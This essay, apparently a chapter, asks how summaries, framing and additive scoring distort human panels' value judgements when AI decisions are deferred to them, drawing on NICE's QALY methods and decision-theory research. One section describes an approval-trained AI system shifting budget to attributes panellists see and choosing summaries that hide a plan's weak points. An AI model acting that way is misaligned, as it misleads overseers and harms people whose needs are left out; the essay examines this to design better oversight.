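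The wording may explain part of this. Respondents also read that the deaths were "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" or "about 2 percent" of the 8.5 million birds on that migration route. Someone who cared about the population's survival, rather than about each bird, could reasonably see little difference between these percentages. But a second experiment in the same study, with 1,607 people, also failed the test. Respondents who named their own figure offered no more for a programme against all oil spills than for one that dealt only with small spills, although the larger programme included everything in the smaller one.

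Economists disagree about whether such surveys measure values at all. The method, contingent valuation, asks people what they would pay for something with no market price. The oil company Exxon paid for the bird study after its tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, expecting the government to use the method to claim damages. Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers, writes in a later foreword that the team chose its topics without guidance from Exxon, but William Desvousges recalls in a preface that the team was responding to a list of research ideas that Exxon had sent out. He had expected the survey to pass the test, and the result surprised him.

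The study influenced a panel of experts convened by a U.S. government agency, which decided in 1993 that surveys of this kind must show that answers change with the size of the harm. According to the OECD, the method remains controversial after thousands of studies. The economist Jerry Hausman, a long-time critic, called it "hopeless" in 2012, while its defenders argue that careful design can solve many of the problems. In the foreword, Boyle cites a review of 28 studies that compared hypothetical payments with real ones and found a median overstatement of 35%. That error is moderate, but this finding doesn't show that people's answers respond properly to the size of the harm.

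If the critics are right, the bird study is weaker evidence about people's grasp of numbers. Respondents may have understood 200,000 and named a sum to express general support for protecting birds. The result would still matter for deferral, because a system that treated those sums as values would assign almost no value to the extra 198,000 birds.

Boyle also points out that respondents saw only one level of harm, whereas shoppers can compare alternatives. In one later study, people who chose between options with different levels were more sensitive to size. This supports showing the panel all three plans together, with the number of people each would leave untreated. Panellists can then see that one number is ten times another, but they still have to decide how much more the larger number matters.

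### Ways around the limits

Expertise increases how much people can hold in mind. Miller describes a psychologist, Sidney Smith, who practised translating groups of binary digits into single numbers and learned to repeat back about 40 digits without error. Twenty people who studied such schemes for only five or ten minutes also improved, but by less than expected, apparently because the translation had not become automatic. A panellist who has had only a few days to learn the vocabulary of pension finance might have the same trouble.

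Grouping can also bring more into a single judgment. An economist might combine the cost of the treatment, the state of pension funds and the growth of production into one idea, affordability, and weigh it against health and fairness. The economist is still relating only about four things, though each contains more. But Halford and colleagues note that such grouping makes some relations inaccessible. While the economist treats affordability as one thing, they cannot also consider whether it is low because of pensions or because of the treatment's price. This difference can matter, because a panellist might accept a plan that strains pension funds but not one that prices out the poor.

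Paper and software remove most of the need to hold considerations in memory. A spreadsheet could also score every plan on fifty considerations, using weights that a panellist supplies, so that all fifty affect the result without the panellist ever weighing them together. If the considerations interact, the panellist must also specify how, which is the judgment that people find difficult. Trying different weights and watching the ranking change may help the panellist find mistakes, but they still need some sense of which ranking looks wrong.

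Taking weeks over a decision helps in two ways. Cowan notes that people who can study new material for long enough form new associations and so build larger chunks. They can also break a complex relation into steps and work through them in order, which goes smoothly when the early answers stay fixed. A panellist who decides on Monday that the oldest should come first, and learns on Wednesday that the treatment barely helps them, has to go back, but a month would give them time to do so several times. Extra time can therefore raise the limit on what someone weighs together, but only as far as they learn to see several variables as one. The chart experiment does not measure how far this can go, because its participants did not spend weeks on a single problem.

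Groups can divide the work, which increases what they know between them, but someone must still relate the parts.

### What "human-scale" can mean

These replies rule out defining a human-scale question by its length. Notes, training and time can make a very long record manageable, while a one-page question may contain six considerations that all affect each other's importance. A human-scale question is better defined as one that the person can decide through steps that each relate only about four things, without losing anything between steps that would change their choice. The number four comes from experiments on memory and charts, so it is only a rough guide for value questions. The steps may draw on chunks the person has already learned, so the same question can be human-scale for a pension specialist but not for a bus driver.

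On this definition, anyone who calls a question human-scale must say for whom, in how much time and with what tools. Otherwise the term would be useless, since almost any question might qualify given unlimited time and help.

The claim that people can represent only a little at once therefore holds best for considerations that interact. If considerations only add up, a panellist can take them one at a time, and a shortage of time is a stronger reason for a summary than any limit on thought. More reading time may not be enough when many considerations interact. An organiser could check whether panellists have weighed them together by changing one fact, such as the speed of production, and asking how their choice would change under different assumptions about the others. Panellists who can answer only by looking up the summary's recommendation remember the question but have not weighed it.

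## What a summary leaves out

An author who cuts forty thousand pages to ten may omit an option, a consideration, the conditions attached to a preference or the uncertainty of a conclusion. Even an author who omits none of these can sway the choice through wording.

### Options nobody lists

Suppose a release plan involves five decisions: who gets the treatment first, who pays, how fast production grows, which countries start and what happens to people who stop treatment. If each decision has four options, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 plans, and a menu of three shows 0.3% of them. Most of the missing plans don't matter, because they are worse than a listed plan or only slightly different from it. The menu fails when it omits a plan that a panellist would have much preferred to all three.

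To avoid leaving out the option panellists would prefer, the writer of a summary has to predict what they value before asking them. A writer who assumes that everyone wants speed may list three fast plans. The panellists can then accurately report which fast plan they like best, but their answers won't show that they would have preferred a slow one. Letting them reject all three plans helps only if they suspect that a better one exists.

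If a summary leaves out a plan, the panellists can still judge the listed plans correctly. Leaving out a consideration can do more damage, because it may distort their view of every plan.

### A single number for health

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses whether new medicines are worth their cost to England's National Health Service (NHS). It has to compare treatments that do very different things, such as extending life by a few months or relieving pain for decades, so it uses the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which combines length and quality of life in one number.

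One QALY is a year of life in perfect health. Analysts calculate QALYs by multiplying years of life by a quality-of-life score, where 1 is perfect health and 0 is equivalent to being dead. In an example from NICE's *Public dialogue on valuing health gains from treating severe conditions*, a person who lives for five years at a score of 1 has 5 QALYs. Five years at 0.5 make 2.5 QALYs.

The score comes from a questionnaire on mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The version that NICE adopted in 2026 offers five answers in each area, up from three, so it can describe 3,125 states of health (5⁵) instead of 243. Researchers ask people how good or bad such states would be and convert the replies into scores. Two patients who give the same five answers get the same score, whatever else differs between their lives.

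NICE then compares the new treatment with current care:

cost per QALY = extra cost ÷ extra QALYs

If a treatment costs £10,000 more than current care and raises quality of life from 0.5 to 1 for one year, it gains half a QALY and so costs £20,000 per QALY. NICE typically accepted treatments that cost no more than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY until April 2026, when the range rose to £25,000 to £35,000. The government decided on the increase, and regulations it introduced in March (UK government, 2026) give ministers a limited power to set the threshold. So elected politicians decide how much to pay for a unit of health, but what counts as a unit was already decided when the QALY was designed.

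By this measure, half a QALY counts the same whether it goes to someone who has lost most of their health or someone who is mildly ill. NICE has twice adjusted its method because that seemed wrong. In 2009 it began giving extra weight to treatments that extend life for people who would otherwise die soon. The Office of Health Economics article *NICE's severity modifier* reports that critics found the criteria too narrow and objected that they ignored improvements in quality of life. Studies of public preferences in the UK typically found no support for giving priority to end-of-life treatments. In 2022 NICE replaced the criteria with a severity modifier, which, according to NICE, can also cover conditions such as cystic fibrosis and hepatitis D.

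NICE's severity modifier depends on how many future QALYs patients lose compared with the general population. NICE multiplies a treatment's QALY gains by 1.2 if patients lose 12 to 18 QALYs, or 85% to 95% of what they would otherwise have. It multiplies them by 1.7 if patients lose at least 18 QALYs or at least 95%. If the two measures give different weights, NICE uses the higher one.

*A Guide to Calculating Severity Shortfall for NICE Evaluations* (Wailoo, 2024) gives the example of patients aged 20 whose condition halves their quality of life and ends it at 70. They can expect 50 × 0.5 = 25 QALYs. Without the condition, they would live in full health to 80 and have 60 QALYs. They therefore lose 35 QALYs, or 58%, which would earn a severity weight of 1.7. The example omits discounting for simplicity, but NICE's method discounts future health by 3.5% a year, which reduces the loss to about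 13 QALYs and the weight to 1.2.

That difference could decide the case. Suppose a treatment for these patients costs £50,000 per QALY before weighting. A weight of 1.7 lowers that to about £29,400, within the normal range, while a weight of 1.2 lowers it only to about £41,700, above the range. Someone who saw only the final figure would not know that it depended on the value question of how much less a year of health counts when it lies decades ahead.

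In 2025 NICE asked members of the public about its severity modifier. Thirty people joined, and 23 completed all four workshops, which lasted ten hours in total. Participants found QALYs useful and close to how they already thought about severity. But they cared about things the calculation omits, including effects on families and carers. They also thought the cut-offs and the weights of 1.2 and 1.7 were arbitrary, and some asked why NICE did not use a sliding scale.

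Before the workshops, very few participants knew that the NHS gets no extra money when NICE approves a treatment, so other patients lose care. After learning this, many changed their views and wanted NICE to use the modifier rarely and only for highly effective treatments. The workshops had no comparison group without this information, so expert talks and discussion may have contributed to the shift. The result still suggests that if a summary omits what a policy displaces, people can support the policy until they find out.

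The participants were surprised to learn that NICE does not know which care its decisions displace. Nobody has this information, so a longer document could not include it either.

The QALY is a useful but incomplete summary, and people have had to keep correcting it. NICE's committees can look beyond the number. Since NICE began operating in 1999, patients, companies and researchers have also had time to find what its measure missed and argue for changes. A panel that rules only once on a new treatment has no such history to draw on.

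### Preferences with conditions attached

People often want something only in certain circumstances, and a summary may record the preference without the circumstances. A panellist might accept the sale of the ageing treatment only if buyers who later lose their income can keep taking it. A vote for the sale leaves out that condition, and a vote against the sale leaves out the panellist's willingness to accept it if the condition is met.

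In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) found many such conditions in people's wishes for chatbots. They analysed answers from 1,500 people across 75 countries, who each wrote a few sentences about how an AI system should behave. Some respondents distinguished between what it should do by default and on request. One wanted a system never to sound human "unless otherwise asked".

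If this respondent compares two chatbot answers and picks the less human-sounding one, the choice does not record their reason or the exception they would make. It also does not show how strongly they feel, or whether they are expressing a personal taste or a view about what is good for everyone.

Even an accurate summary of what people want can hide disagreement. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of respondents, and fewer than a quarter asked for any other value. But some of those who asked for truthfulness wanted claims that experts agree on, some wanted to hear all sides and judge for themselves, and others wanted facts that might be unpopular. "People want truthful AI" is a fair summary of their answers, but a developer couldn't use it to decide how to handle a question on which experts and the public disagree.

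The researchers did not train one model on comparisons and another on written answers, so the study cannot show how much a trained model loses. Developers could recover some conditions by collecting comparisons in many contexts, including ones where the user has asked for a human style. But they would need to guess in advance which contexts matter, and the reasons behind the choices would still be missing.

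The written answers also leave things out. They averaged 40 words, and the median respondent spent 13 minutes on a survey of about 20 questions, so the answers probably show what came to mind first. The researchers then sorted them into categories, and two people who did this independently agreed only moderately. In an earlier attempt, a language model read the answers in sequence and built its own list of categories. The list began well, but as the model read more answers, the categories became too broad or overlapped, and it rarely corrected them.

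### Conclusions without their evidence

In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon used the term "uncertainty absorption" to describe how members of an organisation draw inferences from evidence and pass on only the inferences. The next person receives a firm statement and cannot judge how much confidence the evidence supports.

Suppose a forecaster estimates that between 5% and 40% of people who stop the ageing treatment will age very fast, with a best guess of 15%. An analyst writes "about 15%" in a chapter summary, and whoever writes the ten pages changes this to "a minority". Each step is defensible, but a panellist who mainly wants to avoid disasters would worry about the 40%, while one who goes by averages would use the 15%. How much risk to accept is a value question, and the panellists can't answer it if the summary omits the range.

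Baruch Fischhoff points out in *Communicating Uncertainty* (*Issues in Science and Technology*) that decision-makers must guess how strong the evidence is if experts don't tell them. He adds that some experts avoid stating their uncertainty because they think doing so would imply more precision than they have. The forecaster may feel this way about stating the 40%, but leaving it out makes the 15% look more precise than it is.

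Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured what happens when AI agents write summaries that each build on the last. The experiment tested six language models in 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. Each attempt at a world was a "life", scored from 0 to 5 by how far the agent got. The rules of every world fit into 300 characters. In a preliminary check, one model reached the goal in 95.8% of lives when it had a designer's note stating the rules, and in 0.6% without it.

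Liu compared two ways of learning the rules. In one, a single agent played eight lives and kept its full history. In the other, eight agents played one life each, and every agent after the first inherited only a note of up to 300 characters from its predecessor. All six models did worse with the notes. In the later lives, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, averaged 4.41 points with its full history and 3.77 with notes, compared with 1.96 with no knowledge of the rules. The notes therefore lost 0.64 of the 2.45 points gained from the full history, or 26%. Across the six models, this share ranged from 19% to 48%.

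The length of the notes explained only part of the loss. Liu ran another version in which each agent still received only 300 characters, but the writer could read the full record of all earlier lives. On the ten worlds where each model had lost the most, this recovered 70% of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82% for GPT-6 Astra, the two strongest models, and 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. Most of the stronger models' loss therefore came from writing summaries of summaries.

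According to Liu, some rules can be seen only by comparing several lives. A writer who has seen only one life doesn't know which observations will matter and leaves them out, so later agents can't make the comparison. The notes fit this account. With GPT-6.1 Sol, a fact missing from one note appeared in the next only 14% of the time. When a note stated a fact wrongly, the next note repeated the error 60% of the time and corrected it 16% of the time.

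An obvious remedy for uncertainty absorption is to ask writers to mark which rules they have verified and to record observations they cannot explain. Liu tried this, and it had little effect. With notes of 1,500 characters, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 3.49 under these instructions and 3.83 without them.

The experiment concerns facts that AI agents learned in small, artificial worlds, and Liu does not claim that the losses would be the same size in real work. Value questions also have no answer key. But the problem of assembling the facts on which a ruling depends does carry over. A reader might see the danger of stopping the ageing treatment only by reading several forecasts together, and could miss it if separate agents had summarised each forecast first. Whoever writes the ten pages should therefore work from the forecasts themselves, as far as possible.

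Something similar may happen to values. A panellist might feel that a plan is unfair without being able to say why, and an account of the panel's reasons would probably omit the feeling. A later panel facing a related question could not then work out what had seemed unfair. Liu did not test this, but the results give some reason to keep a record of the discussion as well as its conclusions.

### The same facts in different words

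A summary can influence a ruling even when it offers few options and its facts are correct. In an experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group chose between the same programmes, described by the number of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. The second had a one-third chance of no deaths and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths.

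| Wording | Chose the certain outcome | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths | 22% | 78% |

If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of these people would have switched from the certain outcome to the gamble when the wording changed from lives saved to deaths. Unless a person thought the programmes were equally good, one of those two choices would be worse by that person's own values. One of the wordings would therefore have led them to the worse choice, even though neither contained a false statement.

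Part of the effect may come from what each description omits. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, and a reader could take it to mean at least 200. Stating both numbers for each programme would remove that ambiguity, but the wording would still have some influence because the author must put one of the numbers first.

Whoever writes the ten-page summary has some power over the ruling. They could describe the oldest-first plan by the number of old people it saves or by the number of younger people who die waiting. Both descriptions could be accurate, but the panel might choose differently depending on which one it reads.

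### When a system improves only what people see

So far, the plans have been fixed, and the author has only chosen what to say about them. The problem gets worse when a system can also change the plans to make their summaries look better.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and an AI system whose objective includes only some of them. The person wants more of every attribute, but resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another. They prove that if the system keeps improving its objective and settles in a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could score higher by trading a little of it for more of an attribute in the objective, so it would not have settled yet.

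Suppose the ageing plan has a budget of £9 billion. Let x₁ be the amount for making the treatment, x₂ the amount for distributing it and x₃ the amount for helping people who have to stop taking it. A panellist values the plan at

v = ln x₁ + ln x₂ + ln x₃

where ln is the natural logarithm. This means that doubling any of the amounts adds the same value, so an extra pound matters most where there is least money. The summary shows only manufacturing and distribution, and its visible score is ln x₁ + ln x₂.

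| Spending (x₁, x₂, x₃), £ billion | Visible score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 5) | 1.39 | 3.00 |
| (3, 3, 3) | 2.20 | 3.30 |
| (4, 4, 1) | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| (4.45, 4.45, 0.1) | 2.99 | 0.68 |
| (4.495, 4.495, 0.01) | 3.01 | −1.60 |

At first, raising the visible score also improves the plan. An equal split is best for the panellist, and beyond that point the true value falls as the visible score rises. Going from (3, 3, 3) to (4.45, 4.45, 0.1) raises the visible score from 2.20 to 2.99 but cuts the true value from 3.30 to 0.68. The last step in the table raises the visible score by only 0.02 and lowers the true value by 2.28.

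Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same pattern in a simulated content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they reward the system only for revenue and engagement quality. Overall value rises at first and then falls. It eventually falls below its starting point whichever two of the four attributes they reward.

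Driving an omitted attribute to its minimum is not always a disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the true value can fall below any chosen level if two further conditions hold. Roughly, continued change in any direction must eventually become impossible or very bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth stresses the importance of that last condition. If a law guaranteed at least £2 billion for people who stop the treatment, a system that started from (2, 2, 5) would end at (3.5, 3.5, 2). The true value would rise from 3.00 to 3.20, so the panellist would be better off despite the omission. Neth also objects that the other condition excludes cases where there is a limit to how bad things can get, even though optimising a partial measure can do harm in those cases too.

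A summary that mentions every consideration can still lead people to weigh them wrongly. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study objectives that include everything people care about but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. One of their examples is an AI system that runs a restaurant, with an objective that includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If the objective gives satisfaction too little weight, the plan that scores best may be to serve as many meals as possible and satisfy nobody. In the ageing example, suppose the summary mentions support for people who stop but leads panellists to give it a fiftieth of its proper weight. The plan that scores best would then spend about £0.09 billion on support, and its true value would be 0.57.

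Cross and colleagues prove that such harmful objectives can exist, not that they are likely. Their result also depends on which combinations of attributes are possible. If every efficient plan is good for the panellist, wrong tradeoff rates cannot do much harm.

Both results matter more for deferral if training rewards an AI system when people approve its plans. An author with no stake in the outcome may leave support for people who stop out of the summary, but the plan might still fund it well. A system trained on approval will tend to move money from things panellists don't see to things they do see. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training reinforces whatever earns approval.

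The system can also raise approval by choosing what to show. The plan (4.45, 4.45, 0.1) scores 2.99 when the summary shows manufacturing and distribution, but −0.81 when it shows manufacturing and support. The balanced plan scores 2.20 whichever two amounts appear. If the system picks both the plan and the summary, the lopsided plan wins with the summary that leaves out support. Omissions might otherwise have been random, but now they are most likely where the plan is weakest. The example assumes that each amount contributes separately. If considerations interact, a hidden one can also change what the visible ones are worth.

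Approval gives some protection if it comes late enough. Panellists who meet people harmed by stopping the treatment may withdraw their approval, and a reward based on that later judgment would penalise the omission. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine a related remedy, in which the person regularly updates the objective to include whatever has become most valuable to improve. They prove that repeated updates can lead to the best outcome if the system also leaves the omitted attributes unchanged between updates. At (4, 4, 1), an extra pound for support is worth four times as much as one for manufacturing or distribution, so the next summary should show support. But the person has to know which omitted attribute has become scarce, and a poor summary hides that information.

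### What other summarisers can correct

Besides having independent authors test a summary, organisers can let them write it instead of the system, which makes selective omission much harder. If even one trusted author reported how little the lopsided plan spends on support, the panel could see the problem, and the system would gain much less by cutting that spending.

NICE's severity modifier gives some idea of how outside checks work when the people making a case benefit from its success. Companies submit evidence for their own medicines, and independent committees decide which severity weight applies. *Frequency and Acceptability of Severity Modifier in NICE Technology Appraisals* (2026) examined 18 appraisals in which companies claimed the highest weight, 1.7. Committees fully accepted the claim in ten, applied 1.2 instead in six, and accepted 1.7 only in narrower circumstances in the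 other two. But even when they disagreed, the companies and committees shared a definition of severity. An independent author of a summary would have no such definition to use when deciding how much space to give to support for people who stop the treatment.

Having more authors write summaries also makes accidental omissions less likely. Suppose the full question has 30 considerations and each author independently picks six at random. Any one author omits a particular consideration 80% of the time, but five authors all omit it only 33% of the time, and ten all omit it 11% of the time. Real authors would do worse, because they tend to notice the same prominent considerations. The panel would then have much more to read, unless someone merged the summaries, and that person would again have to decide what to cut.

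Independent authors cannot restore information missing from the record. If the forecasters passed on "about 15%" and discarded the range, every author will start from 15%. If nobody has studied what happens to people who stop the treatment, the authors can at most point out the gap. If the authors are AI systems that were all trained on human approval, they might leave out the same things.

Wording is harder to correct because no version is neutral. Five independent authors might all describe the plans in lives saved because health statistics usually appear that way. The organisers could ask some to describe lives saved and others to describe deaths. If the panels then ruled differently, the organisers would know that wording had influenced the result, but they would still have to decide which ruling to follow.

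## Whether considerations can be weighed separately

A summary could list every consideration in fair wording and still mislead a panellist who weighs them one at a time. That method works only if how much each consideration counts does not depend on the others, an assumption built into many scoring systems and ordinary lists of pros and cons.

### When an additive score is valid

In *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out when people can score an option by adding up its considerations. The score has the form

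v(x) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ)

where xᵢ is the amount of consideration i that a plan provides, vᵢ converts that amount into points and wᵢ is the weight of those points.

With three or more considerations, the main condition for weighing them separately is that the rate at which a person would trade any one for another doesn't depend on the rest. For example, a panellist might give up one year of extra life if the treatment cost £1,000 less. The condition holds only if the panellist would make the same trade whether the treatment reached 10% of people or 90%. An organiser can test this by asking about a trade, changing a third consideration and asking again.

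When a plan's results are uncertain, considerations can be weighed separately only under a stricter condition, called additive independence. The person must care only about the odds of each possible result on each consideration, not about which results occur together.

### Two plans for the ageing treatment

Suppose the treatment is scarce, so governments can give long courses to a few people or short courses to many. Plan A gives 12 extra years of life to 20% of people, and plan B gives 5 extra years to 60%. One panellist judges plans by the average number of years gained across the whole population:

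A: 12 × 0.20 = 2.4 years

B: 5 × 0.60 = 3.0 years

By this standard, B is better.

Now suppose the system asks the panellist for tradeoff rates instead of showing them both plans. It starts from a third plan, which would give 10 years to 60% of people. From there, one more year for each recipient would add 0.6 years to the average, and one more percentage point of recipients would add 0.1. The panellist gives exactly these rates, and the system uses them to score both plans:

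A: (0.6 × 12) + (0.1 × 20) = 7.2 + 2.0 = 9.2

B: (0.6 × 5) + (0.1 × 60) = 3.0 + 6.0 = 9.0

A wins, even though the panellist's values favour B. In a country of 50 million people, choosing A would mean losing 30 million years of life.

The panellist's rates are correct for the starting plan, where 60% of people are recipients and an extra year per recipient therefore adds 0.6 to the average. Under plan A only 20% are recipients, so each extra year adds just 0.2, and the score gives A three times too much credit for its long courses. The rates work for plan B because it has the same share of recipients as the starting plan and differs only in years. They fail for plan A because both the share and the years change. Rates that people give for one plan are therefore most reliable for similar plans.

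A logarithmic scale would help in this case, because the panellist multiplies years by share and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. On that scale A scores ln 12 + ln 0.20 = 0.88 and B scores ln 5 + ln 0.60 = 1.10, so B wins.

The new scale doesn't help if the results are uncertain. Suppose one gamble gives an equal chance of 12 years for 60% of people or 5 years for 20%, and a second gives an equal chance of plan A or plan B. In both gambles, 12 years and 5 years are equally likely, and so are 60% and 20%, so an additive score must rate the gambles equally. But the first has an expected average gain of 4.1 years and the second only 2.7. A panellist who goes by the expected average would prefer the first, so additive independence fails.

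Sometimes no scale works even when the results are certain. A panellist may want people to live as many extra years as possible if they are in good health, and as few as possible if they are in constant pain. No fixed number of points for a year can represent both preferences.

### Weights that change with context

Philosophers have long argued that values can depend on each other in this way. In 1903 G. E. Moore called a whole an "organic unity" if its value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. One example, which draws on Kant, is that many people think it is good when a virtuous person is happy but bad when a vicious person is. If happiness always added the same amount of value, it would improve both situations equally.

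In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) criticised a common form of moral argument which assumes that a consideration has the same weight in every case. James Rachels had used it in 1975 to argue that killing is no worse in itself than letting someone die. Rachels imagined a man who drowns his cousin and another who finds his cousin drowning and lets it happen. Neither man seems worse than the other, so Rachels concluded that the distinction between killing and letting die could not matter in euthanasia either. This follows only if the distinction has the same effect in every context. A panel could make a similar mistake by comparing a free plan with a paid one in a country where everyone can afford the treatment, and concluding that price never matters.

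Jonathan Dancy makes a more general claim, holism about reasons. A feature that counts in favour of an action in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. In *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, Dancy discusses Derek Parfit's example of adding people with worthwhile lives to the world without affecting anyone else. If the new people are worse off than the rest, the result is unequal. Parfit calls this inequality a bad feature but says it does not make the outcome worse when it arises in this way. A panellist might similarly object to unequal access to the ageing treatment if rich buyers take doses from others, but not if nobody loses a dose.

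In some cases, no fixed weights give the right answer. Keeling (2021), in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, discusses someone deciding whether to go for a run. Heat and rain are each a reason to stay in, but rain makes heat more bearable. Suppose the person should run if it is both hot and rainy or if it is neither, and should otherwise stay in. Let heat have weight w₁ and rain w₂, and count each as +1 when present and −1 when absent. The person should run when the weighted sum is at least zero. Hot, dry weather then requires w₁ − w₂ < 0, and cool, wet weather requires w₂ − w₁ < 0. Adding these gives 0 < 0, which is impossible.

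Keeling thinks defenders of additive weighing can explain this example away, but raises a different problem. Some decisions require two reasons together, while in others either reason is enough. In the same model, one reason that is present and another of equal weight that is absent sum to zero. If zero is enough to justify acting, the model cannot represent cases that need both reasons, and if it is not, the model cannot represent cases where either is enough. Unequal weights don't help, because the heavier reason then decides alone. A panel could easily want both kinds of rule. It might approve a release only if the treatment is safe and someone funds support for people who stop, but halt the release if either condition later fails.

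Adding a starting value to the sum, negative for a "both" rule and positive for an "either" rule, would solve the arithmetic. But Keeling argues that no plausible change to the model avoids the dilemma. The starting value may still be useful for a panel, but whoever sets it must first know which rule the panellists want.

A consideration can also depend on decisions in other cases. For example, a panellist may want every region to get roughly its fair share of the treatment, and so need to know where earlier doses went before deciding whether the next should go north or south. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, call such priorities inseparable and show that choices between two outcomes in a single case can fail entirely to reveal the strongest of them.

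### What a better list can repair

Defenders of additivity can reply that these examples use the wrong list of considerations. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes this reply to the example about virtue and happiness. A virtuous person's happiness is good because they get what they deserve, and a vicious person's happiness is worse because they don't. If desert is on the list, its weight need not change between the two cases. Schwarz treats additivity as a constraint on how people should organise their thinking about value, so they should revise any list that violates it. Keeling describes a related reply, associated with Roger Crisp, which applies additivity only to ultimate reasons, not to reasons derived from them.

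Sometimes the revised list is shorter. In the two-plan example, "average years gained" can replace the separate items for years and share, so the plans score 2.4 and 3.0 without weighing. But this measure treats 12 years for one person as equal to one year for each of 12 people. A panellist who disagrees would need other items on the list, such as how many people gain nothing.

When no single idea captures an interaction between features, the list of things to weigh has to grow. Ten features form 45 pairs, so a score that allows for every pair needs 55 weights and a starting value. A computer can handle that many numbers, but few panellists could supply them with confidence. A score that allows for every combination needs as many numbers as there are possible plans, so the panellist might as well judge every plan separately.

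*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that real decisions involve too many interacting variables for any computer to evaluate every combination. This is a good argument against trying to write a complete formula for human values. It is weaker against having a panel compare three plans, because the panel needs to consider only the interactions that affect how those three rank. Someone still has to find those interactions, and a ten-page summary has little room to explain them.

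### How a list changes people's weights

Adding detail to a list can also change how much weight people give each part. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weigh three objectives described using three, four, five or six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the parts described in more detail. This splitting bias appeared with several methods of asking for weights, but it was somewhat smaller when the researchers derived weights from judgments of whole options than when people weighed each attribute. Weber and colleagues suggest that attributes are easier to notice and recall when they are spelled out.

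*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* proposes another explanation, that people start with equal weights for every item and adjust them too little. Suppose a panellist would ideally give health 50%, fairness 30% and cost 20%, but moves only halfway from equal weights towards these figures. With three items, fairness starts at 33% and ends at about 32%. If fairness is split into four items, it starts at 67%, because it now makes up four of the six items, and ends at about 48%. Health's final weight falls from about 42% to 33%, so fairness now outweighs health even though the panellist's values haven't changed.

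If this explanation is right, organisers can reduce the effect by asking people to divide the weight between health, fairness and cost before showing them the details. They could also give two groups lists with different amounts of detail and compare the results. Neither step shows which weights are correct, since people may also give a consideration too little weight when a short list leaves out what it involves, and a panellist who reads about four kinds of unfairness may have learned something from the detail.

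The right weights also depend on the range of plans being compared. Suppose a panellist thinks the difference between the worst and best plans on extra years matters as much as the difference between the worst and best on cost, and so gives them equal weight. If the author then adds a plan that doubles the range of years, the weight on years should double relative to cost, assuming each year is worth the same. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) reports experiments in which people adjusted their weights too little when the range changed. If this panellist kept the weights equal, each extra year would count half as much as before. An author could therefore change how the other plans rank by adding an extreme one that nobody would choose.

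### Options that are neither better nor equal

In the examples so far, the panellist has exact weights, even if they depend on context. Some philosophers think people often have no exact weights, however much they know about the options.

*Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) explains the main argument using an example from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Someone has tasted an apple pie and a lemon sorbet and thinks neither is tastier. If they were equally tasty, any improvement to the pie would make it tastier than the sorbet. Whipped cream improves the pie, but the person may still not find it tastier than the sorbet. So the two were not equally tasty to begin with, even though neither was tastier.

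*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equal. Goodman uses the word for options that have no common unit of measurement. Choosing between such options need not be difficult. Most people could easily choose between falling in love and watching television, though no unit measures both. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang describes a narrower relation called parity. Options on a par can be compared and have roughly similar value overall, but they differ in kind, and neither is at least as good as the other. Chang calls choices between such options hard choices, and gives the example of choosing between being a doctor and being an architect.

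The pie argument depends on people having a fine enough sense of what they prefer. If a person fails to notice a very small difference in taste, one dessert could be slightly better after all. Some philosophers hold that all hard choices are like this and that people don't know which option is better. Wang disagrees and calls this a minority position, citing Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother. Even with perfect forecasts of both outcomes, he might not have known what to do.

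The disagreement matters less for deferral than it may seem, because the system can't get exact weights by asking a panellist who has none or who cannot find them. If the panellist has none, a score that uses exact weights adds something the panellist never supplied.

### Bringing people in at hard choices

Chang proposes that AI systems should recognise hard choices and wait for people to decide them. Chang holds that a machine may flip a coin when it faces uncertainty, vagueness or options that cannot be compared, because the relation between the options does not rule this out, but that it may not do so when options are on a par. People can instead commit to one of those options, which gives them a new reason to choose it. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports Chang's view that predicting a commitment is no substitute for the person making it, because human and machine values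 will otherwise diverge.

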